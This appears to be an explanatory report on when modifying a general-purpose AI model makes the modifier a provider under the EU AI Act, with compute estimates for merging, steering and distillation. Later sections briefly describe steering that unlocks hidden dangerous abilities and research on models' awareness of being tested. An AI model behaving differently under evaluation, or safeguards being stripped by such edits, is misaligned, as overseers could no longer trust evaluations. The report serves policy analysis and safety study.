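The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is normally the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another organisation's model also becomes a provider. They describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding.

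A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't know or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

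The rough calculation in the guidelines is 6 times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The table applies this to a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Work | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Threshold for a modifier | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33% |
| Fine-tuning ten experts on 100 million tokens each | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.007% |
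| Adding the ten task vectors | about 2 × 10¹¹ | one part in 4 trillion |

The arithmetic of a merge could never reach the threshold. Computing a steering vector could not plausibly reach it either, and adding the vector at run time leaves the weights unchanged.

It is less clear whether the experts' training should count. Under the guidelines, when a developer merges weights, the compute used to train them counts toward the model's cumulative total. But the rules for modifiers don't mention merging, and the instruction on merging concerns cumulative compute, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model has systemic risk. Even if the experts' fine-tuning counts, the example is far below the threshold. A merge could cross it only if the source models had received further training equivalent to more than 5 trillion tokens for this model.

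If each expert's full history counted, including the pretraining it shares with the others, any merge of two fine-tuned copies would exceed a third of the original compute. That can hardly be what the Commission means by exceptional circumstances.

Merging could matter more for the original provider. The Commission treats a provider's own merges as part of the same model's lifecycle, so they don't create a new model, but the provider must keep its documentation and any risk assessment up to date. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²³ for each of ten experts. If it merges the experts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If it instead distils them into one student, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the experts. The compute used to train the student and generate any private training data would still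 count, but the total could stay below that level.

A compute threshold is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to the effect of an edit that takes little compute. Davidson and colleagues found large gains from fine-tuning that took less than 1% of the original training compute, and weight arithmetic and steering can take far less. The main test in the Commission's guidelines is still whether the model has changed significantly, so the Commission could perhaps treat a powerful edit that takes little compute as an exception to the threshold. It also expects to revise its approach as technology changes.

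### Open weights and hosted models

The risk that a test becomes out of date depends on who can edit the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can merge, steer or fine-tune them, and the developer can't withdraw the copies or monitor what people do with them. A developer testing a model before release therefore has to account for edits that nobody has invented yet.

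Hiding a dangerous ability offers little protection against someone who has the model's weights. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of examples to find a direction that unlocked a model, and that person could try the same method. Circuit-breaking resisted the fixed edits they tested, but this does not show that it would resist fine-tuning.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, and users send requests through a website or API. The developer can test each edit before switching it on, watch for misuse, and withdraw the edit if something goes wrong. Users can still improve the model's results with better prompts, tools and repeated attempts, so the original test can become outdated too.

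A service that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model falls between the two cases. The customer supplies the data, but the developer usually holds the resulting weights. The European Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them has modified the model. The developer can also inspect the training data and test the tuned model, but it can do neither when someone edits a downloaded copy.

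Keeping a model's weights private makes independent checks harder. Researchers can study test awareness in open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, steers six that have between 7 and 49 billion weights. But outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's steering tests on Claude unless the company gives them access to the model's activations.
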